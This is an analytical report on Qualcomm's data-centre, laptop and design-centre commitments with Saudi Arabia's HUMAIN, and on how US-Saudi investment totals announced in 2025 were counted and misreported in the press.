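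Qualcomm's revenue targets for data centres have grown quickly. In June 2026 it set a goal of more than $15 billion a year by its 2029 financial year (Qualcomm, 2026), and in July it set a target of $5 billion for 2027. It kept the 2027 target in November, when it reported a 26% fall in quarterly phone-chip revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Handset Revenue Falls 26% in Fiscal Fourth Quarter* (2026). Neither target includes a published figure for HUMAIN.

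HUMAIN's purchases so far are almost certainly too small to affect Qualcomm's accounts. Telecompaper's *Qualcomm Q4 revenues fall 8% as shift away from smartphones takes time* reported revenue of $43.1 billion for the 2026 financial year. US accounting rules require a company to disclose its dependence on a customer only when that customer provides at least 10% of its revenue, or about $4.3 billion for Qualcomm. A thousand older cards would be worth a tiny fraction of that.

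In September 2026 Amon told Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) that HUMAIN was Qualcomm's first customer when the company began developing its products for the data-centre market. This is true only of the new product line, because Amazon had been renting out servers with Cloud AI 100 chips since 2023. HUMAIN could also have been the first customer without buying many chips. An early customer can help a chipmaker by testing hardware, giving feedback and lending its name, and HUMAIN has at least lent its name.

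Qualcomm's executives were still promoting the Saudi market that month. Albasrawi (2026) reported in *Qualcomm views Saudi AI boom as opportunity for industrial tech* that they saw the best growth prospects there in industrial uses and in "sovereign" data centres, which keep a country's data and computing under its own control.

### Server processors

HUMAIN cannot yet have bought the server processors in the memorandum, because Qualcomm does not have any to sell. Amon said in July 2026 that they would arrive in the 2028 financial year. Qualcomm's *Form 10-K* (2026) states that the company's financial year ends on the last Sunday in September, so the processors would arrive in late September 2027 at the earliest and possibly a year later.

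Accelerators need ordinary processors to supply them with data and manage their work. Until Qualcomm's own processors are ready, HUMAIN's Qualcomm racks will have to use another company's. The memorandum gave no date for this part of the plan, so the delay does not break a promise, but when the companies signed it, this part was at least two years away.

### The Horizon laptops

Progress on devices has been easier to see. In September 2025 HUMAIN unveiled the Horizon Pro, a laptop with a Snapdragon processor that runs ALLaM locally and uses the cloud for heavier work. Middle East AI News reported that every new HUMAIN employee receives one of the company's AI PCs.

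That covers the fourth intention, at least for laptops. Qualcomm had already launched an ALLaM computer with SDAIA, the Saudi government's data and AI authority, at LEAP in February 2025, three months before the memorandum and before HUMAIN existed.

A second model, the Horizon Ultra, followed on 31 August 2026. HUMAIN designed it over more than 12 months with Qualcomm's support, according to Qualcomm (2026), and businesses could buy it from 20 September through a Saudi partner, AlFalak. Its Snapdragon X2 Elite chip has an 18-core processor from the Oryon family, which originated in the Nuvia purchase. It also has a graphics processor and a neural processor, which is designed to run AI models on little power. Software can divide a job among the three processors.

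The Ultra runs Microsoft Windows, but HUMAIN plans to introduce its own system, HUMAIN OS, on the line in 2027. The launch announcement promised local AI but did not mention ALLaM, which is surprising given the memorandum and the first laptop. ALLaM may still come with the machine, or HUMAIN may have decided that business customers care more about Windows.

HUMAIN's software also runs on other Qualcomm laptops. On a call in April 2026, Qualcomm listed HUMAIN ONE, a set of AI agent tools that HUMAIN also sells through AWS, among the programs running on its Snapdragon X2 computers (Qualcomm's *Q2FY26 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026)). The list also included products from Anthropic, OpenAI and Perplexity, so its inclusion was hardly a special arrangement.

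The third intention, using devices to bring work to HUMAIN's cloud, is the hardest to judge. A Horizon laptop can send work there, but the companies have published no laptop sales figures and no measure of how much cloud computing the owners use. The third intention also conflicts a little with the fourth, because any job that ALLaM can finish on a laptop does not need to go to HUMAIN's data centre.

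### The design centre

Qualcomm planned the Qualcomm Design Center with the communications ministry as well as HUMAIN. Chip designers write and test the plans for a chip, and factories elsewhere, mostly in Taiwan, manufacture it. A design centre therefore needs engineers and expensive software but no factory, so it was one of the cheaper promises of the Riyadh forum. It could matter more to Saudi Arabia in the long run than a shipment of accelerators, because engineers keep their skills after the hardware becomes obsolete.

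It is unclear whether the centre has opened. Qualcomm did not mention it in its October 2025 announcement with HUMAIN or in either of their announcements at LEAP in August 2026. That is only weak evidence of a delay, because the ministry might well announce the opening itself.

Neither Qualcomm's Riyadh office nor its AI Engineering Center would fulfil the promise of a design centre, though either is easily confused with one. A company can open an office to sell chips, or hire engineers to adapt customers' AI software to existing chips, without designing any semiconductors in Saudi Arabia.

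## The other agreements, the official totals and the press reports

Qualcomm's memorandum included no sum, but other agreements from around the time of the Riyadh forum came with very large ones. The White House presented some of these agreements as part of a $600 billion Saudi investment in the United States, although much of that money had not been committed and did not come from Saudi Arabia.

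| American side | Saudi side | Sum | Form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cisco | HUMAIN | None given | "Multi-year initiative", no contract mentioned |
| Groq | The Saudi state | $1.5 billion, dating from February 2025 | "Commitment" to pay for more chips |
| Supermicro | DataVolt | $20 billion, an estimate of the products' value | Non-binding memorandum |
| Google, Oracle, Salesforce, AMD and Uber | DataVolt, as a fellow investor | $80 billion | Joint pledge, known from one sentence |

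### Cisco, Groq and Supermicro

Cisco (2025), the networking company, announced that it would help HUMAIN build AI infrastructure, but gave no price, quantity of equipment or completion date. Abdullah Alswaha, the Saudi communications minister, still called it an "investment" in the same press release. The clearest figure was for training, with free courses for 500,000 people over five years.

By November 2025, Cisco, AMD and HUMAIN had a more definite project. They planned a data centre that would start at 100 megawatts and could grow to 1 gigawatt, according to Arab News' *The full list of Saudi-US deals clinched in Washington* (2025). Alswaha apparently gave the same two figures on stage at the Washington forum, and many reports attached them to the AWS AI Zone. He may have been thinking of the Cisco and AMD project, or HUMAIN may have used the same round numbers for both projects.

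Groq, a startup that designs chips for inference, secured a $1.5 billion commitment from Saudi Arabia before HUMAIN existed. Its announcement, *Saudi Arabia Announces $1.5 Billion Expansion to Fuel AI-powered Economy* (2025), is dated 10 February, three months before the Riyadh forum. According to Reuters' *AI chip startup Groq secures $1.5 billion commitment from Saudi Arabia* (2025), Groq already had a working site in Dammam and its export licences, and it expected to receive the money during 2025. In May, Groq announced only that it had become "an official inference provider for HUMAIN", so the $1.5 billion was not a result of the forum.

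This deal was fairly advanced, but Peddie reported that delays in the Saudi supply contract had lowered Groq's forecasts. In December 2025 Nvidia paid to license Groq's technology, and some of Groq's executives joined Nvidia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025). It is unclear how much of the $1.5 billion Groq received.

Supermicro, an American server maker, and DataVolt, a Saudi data-centre developer, described the same deal differently. On 13 May DataVolt announced a $20 billion "partnership agreement" in a release that insideHPC published as *Saudi Data Center Company DataVolt in $20B Deal with Supermicro* (2025). Three days later Supermicro (2025) called it a memorandum of understanding and warned investors that it was not binding and that the companies still had to negotiate one or more definitive agreements. It described the $20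 billion as the "estimated minimum market value" of the products the companies had in mind.

Supermicro's account is safer to rely on. Supermicro's shares trade in the United States, where investors can sue a company that overstates a sale, and this sale would have exceeded its revenue of about $15 billion in the 2024 financial year. A reader of DataVolt's release would reasonably have counted $20 billion as committed, although the memorandum did not oblige DataVolt to buy anything.

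### The $80 billion pledge

The largest technology item appears in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) from the day of the Riyadh forum. According to the fact sheet, DataVolt and five American companies (Google, Oracle, Salesforce, AMD and Uber) "are committing to invest $80 billion" in advanced technology "in both countries". The White House did not break the sum down by company or country, or give a deadline. The fact sheet does not mention HUMAIN, AWS or Qualcomm.

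Other announcements may account for some of the $80 billion. Google Cloud's part was $10 billion, for a project with HUMAIN, according to Washington Technology's *US and Saudi Arabia announce tech investments in new partnership* (2025). Oracle (2025) promised to invest $14 billion in Saudi Arabia over ten years. Bisnow reported that AMD and HUMAIN had a $10 billion partnership to build data centres in the US and Saudi Arabia, though some of that money would be HUMAIN's.

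DataVolt also planned to invest $20 billion in American data centres and energy infrastructure. With that included, the four sums come to $54 billion, which leaves $26 billion for Salesforce and Uber, a large amount for a business-software company and a ride-hailing company. The White House may have counted other spending by the six companies, but it declined to give more detail when asked, according to Axios' *Trump claims victory on squishy Saudi investment promises* (2025).

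### How officials arrived at $600 billion

The $600 billion total came before the deals. In January 2025, the crown prince promised that amount over four years, as Fortune (2025) reported, but nobody had published a list of agreements yet.

*Trump and MBS tout $1 trillion pledge as details remain elusive* (Dlouhy, Lowenkron and colleagues, 2025) reports three different totals from the forum in May. The White House announced $600 billion, Trump and the crown prince both spoke of $1 trillion a few hours later, and signs in the hall listed a little over $300 billion in deals.

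The smallest figure covered only signed agreements, of which there were 145, according to EnterpriseAM's *The Kingdom commits USD 600 bn in US investments*. The rest of the $600 billion was to follow in the coming months, and $1 trillion in a "second phase". Arab News' *Saudi Arabia signs deals worth more than $300bn with US* reports that the crown prince spoke of $600 billion of investment opportunities, a much weaker term than the White House's "commitment".

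Axios calculated that the deals the White House itemised added up to $282.8 billion, less than half of the headline total. They fall into three groups.

| Items in the May fact sheet | Billions of dollars | Share of the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saudi purchases of American arms, aircraft, turbines and services | 163.0 | 58% |
| The six-company pledge, "in both countries" | 80.0 | 28% |
| Saudi projects and joint funds, mostly for the United States | 39.8 | 14% |

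The White House called the whole $600 billion a commitment "to invest in the United States". Only the last group and whatever part of the $80 billion was Saudi money for American sites clearly fit that description. DataVolt appears in two of the groups. If the $80 billion includes its $20 billion for American data centres, that amount is counted twice and the list comes to $262.8 billion.

The AWS plan is not on the list, though it may be among the "many other deals" that the White House mentioned without naming. It would be odd to count the plan as Saudi investment in the United States, because the AI Zone is a project in Saudi Arabia partly funded by an American company.

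### The case for counting pledges

Saudi officials had said early on that the $600 billion included more than investment. Faisal Alibrahim, the economy minister, told an audience at Davos in January 2025 that it covered "investments, procurement, public and private sector", according to Reuters.

There is a reasonable case for counting this way. A Saudi order for aircraft supports American jobs, just as a new factory would. Arms contracts and data centres also take years to pay for, so counting only money already spent would miss most of what the two governments had arranged. And some Saudi money does arrive. The Public Investment Fund has put about $170 billion into the American economy since 2017, including $58 billion of purchases, according to the Saudi investment ministry's release, *Saudi-US Investment Deals Worth US $575 Billion to Reshape the Future Economy* (PR Newswire, 2025).

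Simon Johnson, an economist at MIT, accepted part of this argument in an interview for *Saudi Arabia's $600 billion promise to the U.S. needs oil prices* (Ivanova, 2025). He said that announcements are always "at the high end" but "the sign is positive", and that big investments do not happen overnight.

The argument supports counting long-term pledges, but it does not make this one plausible. Spending $600 billion over four years means $150 billion a year. The fund's $170 billion works out at roughly $20 billion a year, and American goods exports to Saudi Arabia were $13.2 billion in 2024. Tim Callen, a former International Monetary Fund official at the Arab Gulf States Institute, calculated that the United States' share of Saudi imports would have to be five times as large. Maya Senussi of Oxford Economics expected the pledges to "only partly materialise" within the four years, because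 oil revenue was falling and the government had expensive projects at home.

The $1 trillion figure is even harder to defend. *The Saudi Trade and Investment Commitment to the United States in Perspective* (Callen, 2025) puts it at about 80% of Saudi Arabia's annual output and 40 times what the kingdom buys from the United States in a year. Callen could not tell over what period the Saudis were supposed to spend it. Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute also complained that the timeframe was unclear, and told Fox News that "investment" here "really means purchases".

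The reporters Magid, Saini and Mills tried to check the total for Trump's whole Gulf tour, which the White House put at more than $2 trillion. They found a little over $700 billion of specific deals, including up to $549 billion of corporate agreements, many of them non-binding memoranda. Aramco, for example, announced 34 deals worth up to $90 billion, but most were non-binding and had no value attached. When the reporters asked about the figures, a White House spokeswoman called the agreements "great news for American companies and workers" but did not explain the calculation.

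In 2017, during his first term, Trump claimed $450 billion of Saudi deals, but trade and investment between the two countries came to less than $300 billion from 2017 to 2020, and some of that would have happened without any pledge.

The early evidence on the new pledge is also weak. In *The Trump Presidency, Iran War, and U.S.-Gulf Economic Relationship*, Callen (2026) found from official data that Gulf countries made little new direct investment in the United States in 2025. Saudi investors then sold a net $19 billion of American financial assets in the first months of the Iran war. Callen warns that the data omit holdings that pass through offshore centres, which could exceed $100 billion for Saudi Arabia. American goods exports to the kingdom, however, rose by about a quarter in the year to February 2026, before the war disrupted shipping.

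### Double counting at the Washington forum

In November 2025 the crown prince raised the pledge to "almost $1 trillion", according to the White House, which published no itemised list. He gave no timetable, and the next day Trump asked him to raise the pledge to $1.5 trillion, according to Daily Sabah's *MBS, Trump tout trillion-dollar ambitions in key US-Saudi talks*.

Trump told the Washington forum that companies were signing $270 billion of "agreements and sales" that day, though no full list was immediately available, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Says $270 Billion in Deals Being Signed at US-Saudi Forum* (2025). The Saudi investment ministry put the figure at $267 billion, added $307 billion from May, and announced a total of $575 billion. That total for both forums was less than the $600 billion that the White House credited to the first alone.

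Yeni Şafak's *Saudi Arabia says investment deals with US have reached $557 billion* (2025) gave a different running total. $307 billion and $267 billion add up to $574 billion, so someone probably swapped two digits. Arab News gave the same $557 billion as an estimate for the November visit alone, about twice the ministry's figure for the new deals.

The ministry may have counted the AI Zone in its running total twice, once at each forum. AWS and HUMAIN restated the plan's $5 billion May budget in November, alongside a new figure of up to 150,000 accelerators. If the ministry counted it both times, the plan added $10 billion to the total instead of $5 billion. Outsiders cannot tell whether this happened, because the ministry published no sums for individual technology deals.

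The ministry listed "150,000 AWS GPUs" among the results of its technology agreements, which it valued at $57.7 billion in total. That phrase omits "up to" and wrongly describes Amazon's own Trainium chips as GPUs.

Its breakdown by sector adds up to $419.5 billion, which is more than the total for the Washington forum alone but less than the total for both forums, perhaps because the ministry presented the sector figures only as highlights. The breakdown includes at least one old deal, the $4.9 billion purchase of the game maker Scopely, which Savvy Games Group, a PIF company, completed in 2023. The same sector includes the $55 billion purchase of Electronic Arts, yet its total is only $28.7 billion, so the ministry must have counted some deals at less than their full price.

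Lists without prices can cause the same problem. Arab News listed HUMAIN's partnership with xAI and a 500-megawatt project with Nvidia as separate items. The two are probably one project, because the ministry described a 500-megawatt deployment for xAI, whose Saudi data centre was to use Nvidia chips. The "full list" also left out the AI Zone.

### Press reports compared with the primary texts

*U.S. to Supply Middle Eastern AI Hubs* (2025), a newsletter article, made the biggest error about HUMAIN. It described the $80 billion as a combined investment "in Humain" by Google, IBM, Oracle, Qualcomm, Salesforce and others. The fact sheet describes the money as investment in technology in two countries and does not mention HUMAIN, IBM or Qualcomm. The article implies that American companies had promised HUMAIN 16 times the AI Zone's budget and that Qualcomm had pledged part of the money, although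 Qualcomm's memorandum contained no sum.

The newsletter also listed AMD's $10 billion separately, although AMD is one of the six companies behind the $80 billion. A reader who adds up the newsletter's Saudi items could therefore count AMD's money twice. The newsletter correctly dated Groq's $1.5 billion to February.

MT Newswires' *Amazon Web Services Announces $5 Billion AI Partnership With Saudi Arabia's Humain* (2025) contains a smaller mistake, reporting that AWS "would invest $5 billion" in partnership with HUMAIN. The two companies planned to invest jointly, so the error doesn't change the size of the project but attributes HUMAIN's undisclosed share to Amazon. MT Newswires made clear that the AI Zone was in addition to the $5.3 billion AWS Region.

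Rijo's headline in PPC Land (2026) mistakenly attributed the Region's $5.3 billion to the AI Zone, though the article itself kept the two projects separate. The two sums are similar, so the mistake is easy to miss. Someone who read only the headline would think there was one project instead of two and underestimate the combined plans by about $5 billion. They would also overestimate how far along the AI Zone was, because the $5.3 billion was for a project that AWS expected to open within months.

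Developing Telecoms' *AWS expands Humain AI Zone plans, Saudi Arabia cloud region on track* (2026) dated the AI Zone's first announcement to November 2025, six months late. This makes the project look newer than it is and its slow progress less noticeable. It also separates the AI Zone from its original budget, so a reader who knew about the $5 billion plan from May could mistake the November facility for a second project and count both. The article also reported "up to" 50 megawatts as simply 50.

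Some press reports also changed the verbs in ways that made the investments sound more certain. In the fact sheet, DataVolt "is moving forward with plans to invest" its $20 billion. Washington Technology described the company as "investing" it, which turns a plan into spending. Bisnow wrote of a "plan to spend", and Dlouhy and colleagues quoted the White House's phrase about plans. But the same article reported that the six companies "will invest" $80 billion, where the White House had written only that they were "committing to" the investment.
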